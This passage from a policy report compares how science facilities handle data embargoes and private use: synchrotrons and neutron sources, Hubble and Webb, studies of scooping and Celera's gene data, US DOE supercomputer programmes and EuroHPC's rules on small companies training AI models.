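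The evidence on reuse is worse. Facilities could easily count downloads, and ILL already tells the lead researcher who has downloaded a team's data. But when Götz presented the LEAPS data strategy in November 2025, monitoring searches, downloads and citations was still an objective, with no figures given. ILL has kept its data since its first run in 1973, and Götz and colleagues report that it got few requests for the old files despite the fairly high cost of preserving them. ILL had no searchable catalogue at the time, which may have reduced requests.

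*FAIR data* (Murphy, Götz and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that reanalysed crystallography data on the COVID-19 virus and reinterpreted what some of its proteins do. These are good examples, but there are too few to show how often such reanalysis happens.

The nearest available measurement of reuse comes from RADAR, a general repository for research data. *How are research data referenced?* (2025) found that other works had referenced 27.9% of its datasets. But most of the referenced datasets came out in the same year as the works referencing them, which suggests that authors were citing their own data. Only 21 references came from people who had no part in producing the dataset. Outsiders would probably reference raw beam data even less often, because nobody has prepared them for others to use.

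Reuse isn't yet heavy enough to justify automatic release on its own, so the case rests more on letting others check published results and on the occasional dataset that turns out to matter. PaN-data Europe also argued that open raw data help to expose fraud, which doesn't require many downloads.

### Users' objections and the facilities' replies

Researchers mainly fear that a rival will use their data to publish first. Facilities feared competition too, and ILL worried that research teams would take their experiments to facilities without an open-data rule. Götz and colleagues describe the common template as extremely important in overcoming this concern. If every source has roughly the same embargo, no source loses users by having one. *Understanding perspectives on sharing neutron data at Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, a US study with only 13 participants, found that people who produce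 data were still concerned about competition and misuse, though.

Other users complain that data stays closed too long. In a 2016 exchange on a mailing list of the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), Andy Götz of ESRF explained that the policy lets the lead researcher release data early and is meant to encourage it. One crystallographer responded that the raw data should open as soon as a team's protein structure appears in the public database. That is a fair objection, because voluntary early release relies on goodwill during the period when other scientists most want to check a new result. A better rule might end the embargo at publication or after three years, whichever comes first.

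Poor metadata are a harder problem. Software can record the detector's settings, but only users know how they prepared their samples. Murphy and colleagues warn that in the worst case nobody can tell which sample a dataset came from, and it may then lose its scientific value. They propose that facilities supply the instrument's metadata in a standard format and users describe their samples and analysis. XFEL can reject a data management plan that is incomprehensible or inaccurate. It can also refuse future beam time to users who break its policy, or take them to court. XMaS, a British beamline at ESRF, has similar penalties in its *Data policy*. A court case over a badly labelled sample seems unlikely. More practically, McBirnie and colleagues suggest asking returning applicants whether they complied last time and taking the answer into account.

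The main technical objection at ESRF was storage, as a few staff doubted that it could afford to keep all the data. Managers avoided this objection by agreeing on the metadata first, since metadata takes up very little space. Four full-time staff now run the data service, and ESRF says it can no longer separate the cost of openness from the cost of ordinary data management.

Storing the data from an ordinary experiment adds little to its carbon emissions. Götz estimates that a week's work at ESRF emits over three tonnes of carbon, mostly from running the machine and from travel, while keeping 200 gigabytes on tape for ten years adds about 130 grams. Storage emissions are no longer negligible for some imaging experiments, which now produce a petabyte in a week. That is 5,000 times as much data, and storing it would emit 650 kilograms at the same rate.

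ESRF's raw data grew from 1.3 petabytes in 2020 to 3.6 in 2023, and a single upgraded beamline later produced 1.2 petabytes in six months. The revised policy therefore lets ESRF compress data with some loss of detail, discard useless images, or limit what it stores from the fastest experiments.

Staff have also asked whether ESRF could delete data when no publication has appeared some years after the experiment. That would save a lot of tape, but it would destroy the only public record of experiments whose users never published. If automatic release is meant to avoid relying on users, it makes sense to keep those files longest.

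## Space telescopes and the evidence on embargoes

Space telescopes usually open their data within a year, sooner than European X-ray sources do, and outsiders reuse the data far more. They also offer some of the best evidence on how long an embargo needs to be, because Hubble's operators halved its embargo in 2017 and count the papers that use its data.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs the scientific work of the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. Hubble has been in orbit since 1990, and Webb began science operations in July 2022. NASA leads both missions, the European Space Agency is a partner on both, and the Canadian Space Agency is a partner on Webb.

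### How the data get out

Astronomers compete hard for these telescopes. In Webb's fourth annual round, STScI received 8.6 proposals for every one it accepted, according to STScI's *By the Numbers*. Under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, the institute immediately publishes a winning team's names, its abstract and details of every planned target and exposure, and keeps only the scientific argument confidential.

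After each observation, STScI's software corrects for the instrument's distortions and calibrates the data, and the files go into a public archive called MAST. The embargo starts the day they arrive, and until it ends only the team can open them. After that anyone can download them, whether or not the team has written up its results.

Each visit to a target has its own embargo period, so a team's early data can become public before the telescope has made the later visits. European XFEL instead starts the embargo after the team's last beam time. STScI rarely extends an embargo. According to its *Extensions of Exclusive Access Period*, it usually refuses when funding arrives late or when the person doing the key work is a graduate student writing a thesis. It has agreed when the lead researcher took parental leave and when a member of the team died. European facilities, by contrast, based the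 length of their embargo on that of a PhD.

The default embargo depends on the type of programme:

| Programme | Hubble | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Very small, small and medium | 6 months | 12 months |
| Snapshots (Hubble) and surveys (Webb), made up of short observations | 6 months | 12 months |
| Large | None | None |
| Treasury, meant to serve many kinds of later research | None | None |
| Calibration | None | None |
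| Director's discretionary time | None | None |

In the Webb telescope's fifth round of proposals, programmes of more than 130 hours counted as large. A team proposing a large programme can ask for an embargo on its data, but reviewers may approve the programme and refuse the embargo. A team proposing a smaller programme can give up its embargo to improve its chance of getting telescope time, because reviewers tend to favour proposals that do.

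During the test phase of the European telescope Herschel, teams whose early observations had worked could either keep their 12-month embargo or publish the data immediately and get the observing time back, according to *Managing Research Data in Big Science* (2012). The operators of a public supercomputer could offer the same choice, returning GPU-hours instead of observing time.

STScI (2026) also invites proposals for Webb time from profit-making organisations. The main policies don't mention any fee that would let companies keep their data private permanently. The lack of such an option probably deters few applicants, because there is little commercial demand for data such as the spectrum of a distant galaxy.

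### The dispute over cutting the embargo to zero

Hubble started with a one-year embargo on ordinary programmes, and STScI cut the maximum to six months for observations from late 2017. According to slides that NASA (2023) posted, apparently written before the launch, STScI's director had recommended six months for Webb too, on an advisory committee's advice. Webb has a limited life, and a shorter embargo would help astronomers write better proposals by letting them see earlier results sooner. But NASA's written agreements with the European and Canadian agencies specify a year, and Webb's users got a year.

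The White House reopened the question in August 2022 with a directive on public access to federally funded research. NASA then went further with a new policy that required future missions to plan for no exclusive period and existing ones to work towards that where possible, as KSJD's *James Webb Space Telescope managers weigh whether to release its data* (2023) reported. Supporters of the change said that the public had paid for the telescope, and that immediate release would help astronomers who lack the resources to apply for observing time.

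The astronomer Jason Wright argued in Scientific American against releasing data immediately. Someone could spend years developing an idea and months writing the proposal, and then a stranger could take the data from the archive and publish first. Wright expected researchers to rush to avoid this, which would lower the quality of their work and disadvantage anyone with other duties, such as caring for children. Jackie Faherty, of the American Museum of Natural History, told WNYC's *What's the fairest way to share cosmic views* that she supported open access but disliked constantly worrying about who else was working on the same data. She thought early-career scientists had the most to lose, and suggested letting teams request a short exclusive period as an exception.

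The cut to Hubble's embargo gives little support to Wright's worry, though the worry is plausible. In *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data*, Alessandra Aloisi, who headed STScI's science mission office, told Bartels that the institute had seen no rise in informal reports of scooping, where a rival publishes the same result first. But there was no formal way to complain, and the institute had made the cut itself.

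Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues (2025) have better evidence in *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*, although most of them also work at STScI. They measured the time from a Hubble programme's last observation to its first journal article. In the telescope's earliest rounds, half the programmes had a first paper within about 2.1 years. Since the cut, half have had one within about 1.6 years. But the time had already been falling slowly for decades, and Shaw and colleagues can't see any clear effect of the shorter embargo. If fear of rivals had made teams rush, the time should have fallen faster after 2017.

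That first paper typically appears about a year after the data become public, and the original team usually still writes it. The *WFIRST-AFTA 2015 Report* (2015), a planning study for a later NASA telescope, found no strong link between embargo length and speed of publication, and argued that a team's head start comes more from its planning and preparation than from restricted access.

The embargo still puts pressure on researchers. A postdoc interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) treated its end as a deadline, because rivals could then download the data and publish the same findings first. The Hubble figures don't measure how that pressure affects the quality of a paper or the person writing it.

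Webb's embargo didn't change. STScI surveyed astronomers in early 2023, and its *JWST New and Important Features* then mentioned talks about a shorter but non-zero period. The rules for the round that closed in September 2026 still give ordinary programmes 12 months. So neither telescope has tried a zero embargo on the small projects Wright was defending.

### How many papers outsiders write

Astronomers outside the team that requested the observations now write most Hubble papers. Shaw and colleagues call a paper archival if none of its authors belonged to that team. By 1998, eight years after launch, archival papers had begun to outnumber the teams' own. Shaw and colleagues put the ratio at more than three to one in their summary, but the body of the study implies a ratio above two to one, even with partly archival papers included. Either way, the telescope would have produced far fewer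 papers if its data had stayed with the teams.

Webb is heading the same way. STScI's *Paper Counts* lists 762 Webb papers for 2024. Of these, 420 came from the observing teams, 229 were archival and 103 were a mixture. So by Webb's third year of operations, 44% of the year's papers already relied at least partly on other people's observations.

This differs greatly from X-ray sources, where hardly anyone seems to reuse old data. STScI does the tedious processing itself, so outsiders get files they can use straight away. It also won't normally repeat an observation that the archive already holds, which pushes people towards the archive, and US astronomers can apply for grants to work on archival data. The object being studied matters too, because anyone can observe a galaxy, while a synchrotron user's sample may sit badly labelled in one laboratory's freezer. A trained AI model is closer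 to the telescope data in this respect, because whoever downloads the weights can use them without anything else from the maker.

### What scientists do when they fear being beaten

No telescope programme has assigned embargoes to teams at random, so the nearest evidence on racing comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins, often at synchrotrons. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database with quality scores for each structure. One score is resolution, which measures how fine a detail the experiment could distinguish.

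In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used those scores to test whether competition leads to worse science. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting how many citations it would attract, based on what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between an average structure and one at the edge of the worst quarter.

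Hill and Stein found that the drop in quality on promising proteins was smaller for structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to deposit a wide range of structures and which care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80% of everyone else's. If the drop happened because promising proteins are harder to measure, it should be just as large for these groups. In a survey experiment, researchers who were led to expect more competition also said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

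Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment, which cost around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

I take the main finding to be sound, but it is one step removed from embargoes.

The study measures how rivalry affects quality, and the Protein Data Bank already withholds a structure until its paper is published. An embargo would improve the work only to the extent that it reduced that rivalry.

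### What it costs to lose

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the same database to estimate how much a team loses when a rival publishes first. Scientists usually deposit a structure two to six months before it becomes public. If two teams deposit the same structure during that window, neither can have copied the other, and the team whose structure comes out first wins the race. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

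Losing hurt less than one might expect. Losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though nearly 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the loser got 44% of the pair's total, a long way from winner-takes-all. Losing also reduced citations to a scientist's later work, by 34% for newcomers and 16% for established scientists. The larger drop for newcomers supports Faherty's concern about early-career astronomers.

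Scientists overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations. An embargo therefore protects researchers against something that rarely happens and does less harm than they think. It may still be worth having, because people rush in response to the risk they perceive.

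The races weren't randomised, but the winners were hard to predict from a team's reputation or experience, so the estimates are probably close to correct. The bigger limit is that the races were over protein structures. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it adds little, whereas two astronomers can use the same image to study quite different questions.

### What Celera's temporary rights cost everyone else

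Both of those studies are about the people doing the original work, whereas *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, by the economist Heidi Williams (2013), is about the people who wanted to build on it.

Around 2000 the private company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. In 2001 Celera had sequenced some 1,700 genes that the public project hadn't yet reached. Academics could use Celera's data free for research, but firms had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product. Celera's protection on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and it had sequenced all of them by the end of 2003. So Celera held its rights for two years at most, and everyone knew they would be short-lived.

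Williams compared the genes covered by Celera's rights with genes that had been public from the start, and followed the Celera genes before and after the rights ended. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a disease or trait and the genetic tests based on it. Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30%, and the affected genes still hadn't caught up years after the rights lapsed.

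The main weakness of Williams's estimate is that Celera's genes weren't a random sample. The public project may have sequenced the most interesting genes first, although her comparisons over time partly deal with that. The estimate also takes the sequencing as given, so it doesn't account for anything Celera did to speed up the public project, or for whether the company would have sequenced any genes without the prospect of selling the data.

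Not every kind of exclusivity has this effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, patents made no important difference to later work. This may be because a patent application makes the information public, while Celera's contracts restricted use of the information itself.

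The studies are more consistent than they first appear. A short period of protection can let a team finish its work properly, but withholding something that many others need does a lot of harm, even if it lasts only two years. The same dataset can be one team's unfinished work and everyone else's raw material. STScI sensibly gives an embargo to small projects built around one team's idea and none to large datasets that many people will use.

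### Credit and products

Astronomers and biologists compete for credit, which they keep after an embargo ends. Once an astronomer has published, outsiders who use her data add to her citations. A company that trains a model competes for sales, and if the model's weights become public, a rival can offer the same product the next day. The 21% penalty for being scooped is therefore no guide to what a company would lose.

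Embargoes also work differently for companies. A telescope embargo slows the race between astronomers because rivals need the same data and can normally get them only from the archive. An AI company's rivals train their own models on their own chips, so keeping its weights private for a year won't slow them down. The embargo instead gives the company a period of sales, and the right length depends on how fast its model loses value.

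Celera is the closest match because it had exclusive control of something other firms wanted to build on. Research fell even though academics could use its data for free and businesses could negotiate access, terms similar to the licences on some AI models today. The comparison is strongest for general-purpose models that other developers would adapt, and weaker for narrow products that few outsiders would use, such as a model tuned to one bank's paperwork.

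Celera also paid for its own sequencing, so it could at least argue that it would have had no reason to do the work without exclusive rights. A company using a free public supercomputer can make that argument only for the costs it still pays, mainly engineers and data.

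## How US national supercomputers admit companies

The US Department of Energy also runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and it admits companies to them on easier terms than to its X-ray and neutron sources. In one programme, a company can keep most of its results private without paying for computing time, provided it releases a portion agreed with the laboratory.

The biggest of these machines are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne. The laboratories measure computing time in node-hours. A node is one of the thousands of computers that make up each machine, and each node on Frontier holds four GPUs.

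### Who hands out the time

Three programmes allocate computing time at the two centres. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) awards up to 60%, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) about 30%, and the centres' directors up to 10% at their discretion.

For INCITE, panels of outside scientists rate each proposal, and computing experts check that its software is ready for the machine. A committee of the centres' directors and senior staff then picks the winners. Usually a quarter to a third of new proposals have succeeded, according to the policies INCITE (2024) issued for the 2026 awards. Foreign companies can apply, and eligibility doesn't depend on who funds the research.

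The department controls ALCC more closely. Outside scientists review the proposals, but the department's programme managers choose among them, looking for work that fits its priorities. Applicants must already have funding, from the department or elsewhere. They must also name the departmental priority their research serves and their project's manager or sponsor. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* for the year to June 2027 offers about 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora.

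The directors' share goes mostly to small trial projects, often from teams preparing an INCITE proposal, though the directors can also use it for their centre's strategic goals.

| | INCITE | ALCC | Directors' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | Up to 60% | 10% to 30% of each machine | Up to 10% |
| Who decides | The centres' directors and senior staff, after peer review | Department of Energy programme managers, after peer review | Each centre's management |
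| When | Once a year | Once a year | At any time |
| Can a company keep results private? | Yes, at full cost | Partly, at no charge | Partly, at no charge, at Oak Ridge |

### Secret work under INCITE

A company can keep its INCITE results private if it signs a proprietary contract and pays full cost, but it still has to pass the same peer review as everyone else. It competes with astrophysicists and climate scientists on the merit of its research, and will probably lose. At Brookhaven's synchrotron, by contrast, paying companies skip peer review and get priority.

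The review is also awkward for a company with confidential material. Proposals can't contain any, so a company that wants reviewers to see it must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the INCITE manager at least a month before the deadline. The manager then passes the material to reviewers, who have signed a standard agreement but stay anonymous to the company. Between 5% and 10% of reviewers have come from industry, although they must withdraw if they have a conflict of interest.

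INCITE's policies class a project as proprietary if the user wants to keep the data or results it generates private. As at the synchrotrons, using private software or private input data doesn't by itself make a project proprietary. An engine maker can therefore run its own confidential design software, publish the simulation results and pay nothing.

This definition would cover the most valuable output of AI projects, because a company that kept its model weights private would owe the full cost. Cosine would have to pay for its project.

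INCITE's approach seems better suited to a public AI machine than the synchrotron's quick route. A company that only wants private GPU-hours can rent them from a cloud provider, so a public supercomputer loses little by making such companies compete on merit.

### Taking back unused time

INCITE allocates all its time before the year begins, so the centres may take hours from "significantly underutilized projects" and reassign them to other teams after senior managers have talked to the project's leader. The policies set no threshold or date for this. ALCC scheduled cuts for 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, when a percentage of unused hours goes back to the programme for other projects.

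Without rules like these, many teams might save their hours for the last few months of the year, so the machine would be partly idle early on and have a long queue at the end.

Neither programme has a similar rule for teams that don't release their results. INCITE comes closest, because a team with a multi-year award must show each year that it has met its milestones, and reviewers have turned down some renewals. A centre could make publication one of those milestones.

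### ALCC's "meaningful list"

The Department of Energy's *ALCC FAQ* rules out any project that would require a proprietary contract. Companies can instead sign an industrial partnership agreement, which allows some proprietary work if they release "a meaningful list of research results and data". The laboratory's industry contact must agree before a company submits its proposal.

The terms come from the *Class Waiver for U.S. Industrial Users*, a patent waiver the Department of Energy drew up in 2014. The company owns its data and inventions. The government gets no licence to the inventions and no march-in rights, and can't require the company to manufacture in the US. The company doesn't pay the full cost, and doesn't have to publish any data beyond the list.

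A company that uses Argonne's synchrotron for free gives the government a licence to its inventions and unlimited rights in its data, but it could use Argonne's supercomputer for free and give up only what is on the list.

The waiver covers only research that the company does without the laboratory's scientists and without other federal funding. Foreign-controlled firms need special approval, which can depend on whether they will develop and manufacture the resulting products in the US.

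The department waived charges mainly because many ALCC users were small and medium-sized businesses that couldn't easily afford full cost. But the waiver applies to companies of any size, including multinationals. INCITE adopted similar terms in 2007, and Oak Ridge adopted them for its directors' share in 2009. INCITE's current policies mention only the full-cost route, so the programme may have dropped partial release.

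### How strong the duty to release is

The company and the contractor that runs the laboratory negotiate the list of what the company will release. The waiver doesn't define "meaningful" or set a deadline for the release. It also doesn't specify whether they settle the list before the work starts, when nobody knows the results, or afterwards, when the company knows which ones are worth keeping secret. The laboratories don't appear to publish the lists, so outsiders can't check what a company released against what it promised.

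A list might include projects like GE Vernova's. The company, which makes gas turbines, received 500,000 node-hours on Frontier in 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Integrated Exascale Computational Workflows for Accelerated Material Synthesis* (2025), which summarises that year's ALCC projects. That is about two million GPU-hours, four times Cosine's allocation, though Frontier's chips are older.

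GE Vernova planned to test its in-house simulation software against existing measurements of turbine blades, then use it to improve a nozzle for turbines that burn hydrogen. A useful list of results to publish would include the blade comparison, which other engineers could learn from, but not the nozzle design. A poor list might contain only a few slides reporting that the simulations ran well. Either list could count as "meaningful" if the laboratory agreed.

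Neither side has much reason to insist on a long list. The company wants to give away as little as possible, and the laboratory wants to attract companies, partly because Congress asked the department to show that it was working more with industry.

The penalties are weak too. The department may suspend a user's access for breaking the terms of use, but that means little to a company whose project is over. Since the company owns the data, the government has no obvious right to publish them. At the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the leader of a company project must also sign the facility's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), which requires quarterly reports, a few slides and copies of any publications, but doesn't require the leader to publish anything.

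The list is still easier to check than the synchrotrons' "intend to publish", because it names particular outputs. A laboratory could see in a few minutes whether the company has released them, and so could anyone else if laboratories published the lists.

### How many companies take part

Oak Ridge tested partial release in 2009 with a one-year pilot for at most three company projects. Oak Ridge had two such projects in the first year and nine in fiscal year 2014.

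ALCC made 56 awards in 2025. ALCF's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers* lists those at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, and people at companies lead seven of the 25. Four of the seven are about nuclear fusion: two from General Atomics, one from TAE Technologies and one from Zap Energy. Including GE Vernova's project at Oak Ridge, companies lead at least eight of the 56, or 14%.

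A company can also take part on fully open terms, and the awards list doesn't show which agreement covers each project, so the share of projects that are partly secret isn't necessarily 14%.

One of the seven is close to the work that governments now want to support. Oumi, an AI company, got time on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne, for research on making large AI models more reliable. So ALCC already gives AI companies free time, on terms written before anyone trained large language models on these machines.

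These projects are hard to follow from award to publication. The announcements name the winners and the summaries describe each team's plans, but neither links to the results. General Atomics made the clearest promise, saying that the results of its turbulence simulations would be "immediately available" through a shared database at NERSC, the department's supercomputing centre in California. GE Vernova's summary doesn't name anything the company will release.

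### Three early company projects

The fullest account of company projects on these machines dates from 2009. The Council on Competitiveness' *Feedback on INCITE Program by Industrial Awardees* reports on interviews with three firms that had used INCITE. The Council, whose reports had helped persuade the department to admit more companies, sponsored the interviews in late 2008.

The film studio DreamWorks used a machine at Oak Ridge to test whether its rendering software, which turns digital scenes into finished images, could run much faster on many processors at once. Its award covered two years, but lawyers spent so long on the intellectual property terms that the studio had only about 15 months to work.

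DreamWorks kept exclusive ownership of its software, but doing so limited its collaboration with the laboratory. Its engineer avoided working with laboratory staff on his ideas because the studio worried about who would own anything the staff had seen. "We could've used them; but as a practical matter, we couldn't," he said. He was happy with the outcome and said he would apply again. The account mentions no publication.

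The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble used the same programme for an open project with open-source software. It had no secrets to protect and described the contract process as "very smooth". The third firm, Boeing, valued early access to new hardware and the chance to run larger simulations than it could in-house. It wanted to get discoveries into products before its competitors did, which gave it a good reason not to publish them.

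Interviews with three satisfied customers, conducted for an organisation that favours the programme, can't show how well it works for companies in general. But the contrast between DreamWorks and Procter & Gamble is believable. Secrecy delayed DreamWorks by about nine months and deprived it of most of the expert help it could have had. Under ALCC's current rules, a company that spent nine months on legal negotiations would also have its unused time cut twice before it ran anything. Standard terms reduce the delay, but a list that each company negotiates separately could add some of it back.

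### The Genesis Mission's contracts

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses the Department of Energy's supercomputers and data to speed up science with AI. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the energy secretary to set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections" and the commercial use of what the programme produces.

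In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects for award negotiations, some led by companies. Winners get access to the programme's computing platform, according to The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). They also get federal money, which ALCC users do not, so the department can ask for more in return.

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the model contracts, which come with two versions of the terms on data:

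- **Open:** the government gets unlimited rights in all the data the team delivers, and encourages the team to publish its results.
- **Proprietary:** the team can keep the curated datasets and "Model Data" it produces secret for a fixed number of years. During that time the government may use them and show them to its laboratories in confidence. Afterwards it gets unlimited rights.

The proprietary version in effect puts an embargo on a company's model, and neither INCITE nor ALCC has such an embargo. It presumably covers weights, because the contract's definition of AI artifacts includes them. The department sets the number of years in each contract, and the sample contract leaves it blank.

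This arrangement has two gaps. As at the synchrotrons, the government's rights cover only data that the team delivers, so it may have no weights to release when the secrecy ends. And unlimited rights allow the government to publish a model but don't require it to.

The patent terms are much stricter than ALCC's. The company can own its inventions, but the government gets a free licence and march-in rights, and products based on the inventions must generally be made in the US. One version of the licence specifically lets the government use the inventions to develop and distribute AI models for science.

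For two years after the project, the proprietary data terms also require the team to get the department's approval before sharing unpublished data with foreign-controlled organisations. Anything the team releases to everyone under a free licence is exempt, which gives companies a small reason to release their work openly.

Companies and national laboratories that work together must also agree on who owns the models they make. The department offers templates for these agreements, but the teams themselves negotiate who owns what.

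### Machines shared with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

On some of the newest machines, a company may get time because it helped pay for the hardware. The Department of Energy introduced this model in October 2025 with Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge built around AMD's chips. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), the department and its partners both invest, which cuts the time to build a machine from years to months, and the model "allows for shared computing power". AMD leads the project and Lux uses Oracle's cloud infrastructure, according to OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025).

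In a Reuters report reproduced in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*, a department official said that the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. Reuters reported that this arrangement covers both Lux and Discovery, a larger AMD machine due in 2028. But the department's announcement describes Discovery as an ordinary purchase, so the sharing probably applies only to Lux.

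Lux was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). It entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, at number 14 in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

Argonne has a similar arrangement with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a supercomputer that will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to ALCF's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Nvidia says the partnership includes "industry investments and use cases", which suggests that companies will run their own work on the machine.

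The department doesn't appear to have published:

- how it and the vendors split the time on Lux or Solstice;
- how much each side pays, beyond a combined total of more than $1 billion for Lux and Discovery;
- whether the vendors' projects go through peer review;
- who owns the results of the vendors' work, and whether they must release any of them.

The vendor's share of the cost and its share of the hours matter most, because comparing them shows whether the vendor is getting a subsidy. Suppose a shared machine costs $500 million over its lifetime, including the building and electricity, and the vendor pays $300 million of that. If the vendor uses 60% of the hours, it has paid for what it uses, and the public has little claim on its results. If it uses 80%, it gets $100 million of computing at public expense, and there is a good case for a release condition or a fee. If it uses only 40%,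 it is subsidising the public.

Nobody outside the partnerships can do this calculation for Lux or Solstice. The executive order requires the energy secretary to report to the president on the scope and outcomes of the Genesis Mission's public-private partnerships by 24 November 2026 and every year after that, but it doesn't require the secretary to publish the reports.

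## EuroHPC's open-science rule and its exemption for small companies

EuroHPC lets a small European company train an AI model on a public supercomputer for free and keep the model to itself, but it requires a large company that gets free time on the same machine to share what it learns. The US Department of Energy mostly asks whether a user will publish, whereas EuroHPC also considers the user's size.

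EuroHPC's access rules apply only to the EU's share of each machine's computing time. That share is proportional to what the EU paid, up to half on the largest supercomputers and 35% on mid-range ones. The host countries get the rest.

### Who gets free time

The rules are in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the law that governs EuroHPC. Article 17(6) makes the EU's share of the time free for:

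- public-sector users;
- companies doing research or innovation that Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, two EU funding schemes, pays for;
- companies with a Seal of Excellence, which the EU gives to good proposals it lacks the money to fund;
- small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) doing "private innovation", where appropriate.

The EU usually defines an SME as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An AI start-up with 100 engineers, few sales and a lot of venture capital can therefore qualify.

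### What open science requires

Article 17(7) requires users to follow "an open science approach" in sharing the knowledge they gain from the machines. It exempts only SMEs doing private innovation.

The article defines open science by reference to the law behind Horizon Europe, which covers open access to scientific publications and, with room for exceptions, to research data. That law doesn't mention trained models. A large company could probably publish a paper about its model, keep the weights private and still comply.

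Article 17(7) sets no deadline for publishing and no penalty for failing to publish. It leaves further rules to EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the European Commission and the participating countries sit. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* reduces the rule to one condition for applicants, stating that any European organisation can apply to do research whose results will be openly available. Companies can apply on these terms for Regular Access, EuroHPC's route for large projects, which EuroHPC JU (2025) describes as serving "industry open R&D".

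### Paid time at market prices

Under Article 18, companies that use the machines for commercial purposes pay by use. The Governing Board sets the fee "based on market prices", and the income goes towards EuroHPC's running costs. Commercial users can take up no more than 20% of the EU's time on each machine.

Companies get no discount at this price, unlike with the cost-based fees at US synchrotrons. They therefore have little reason to use public compute, since the same money would buy time from a cloud provider with less paperwork.

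Article 17(7) exempts only SMEs from the open-science rule, so on a literal reading a large company that paid the full market price would still have to follow it. Article 18 allows "specific conditions" for commercial users, and the Board would presumably use them to waive the rule, because hardly any company would pay cloud prices if it also had to publish its results.

| User | Price | Duty to share results | Limit on time |
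|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector researchers | Free | Yes | None in Articles 17 and 18 |
| Larger companies on EU-funded projects | Free | Yes | None in Articles 17 and 18 |
| SMEs doing private innovation | Free | No | 30% of EuroHPC's time, under the AI Factories scheme |
| Companies buying time for commercial use | Market price | Unclear, probably none | 20% of the EU's time on each machine |

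EuroHPC seems to have made little use of paid access. Its general page for applicants describes access as "currently" free, and all its calls for AI companies offer free access too.

The 2021 law also provided for a class of "industrial-grade" supercomputers for industry. The EU would pay up to 35% of the purchase price, and a group of private partners would pay the rest and the running costs. More than five years later, EuroHPC is still trying to buy one. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists, for November 2026, decisions to cancel a tender for an industrial-grade machine called INNOVATE and to approve a new tender.

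### Why small companies are exempt

The regulation's preamble calls for more "industrial and market take-up" of supercomputing, and small firms are the hardest to bring in. The exemption spares them both market prices, which they can rarely afford, and a duty to publish, which could let larger rivals use their work.

The exemption dates from July 2021, when lawmakers mostly had simulation in mind. The preamble's examples include drug design, virtual testing, new materials and engineering. The exemption is easy to defend for a small firm that simulates a pump and still has to build it, but harder for one that trains an AI model.

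In September 2023 the Commission announced that it would open EuroHPC's supercomputers to start-ups to train AI models. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) made the legal change, which took effect on 9 July 2024, according to EuroHPC JU (2024). It created "AI factories", supercomputing centres with machines suited to AI and staff to help people use them. It also promised start-ups and SMEs dedicated access to these machines, but only for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values.

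The amendment did not change Articles 17(6), 17(7) or 18, so the exemption for private innovation came to cover the training of large models. The amendment does not address who should keep those models.

### Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale

EuroHPC now offers AI companies three kinds of free access, all meant for SMEs and start-ups. The sizes below come mostly from *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

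| | Playground | Fast Lane | Large Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 5,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 50,000 to 2.4 million |
| Longest project | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |
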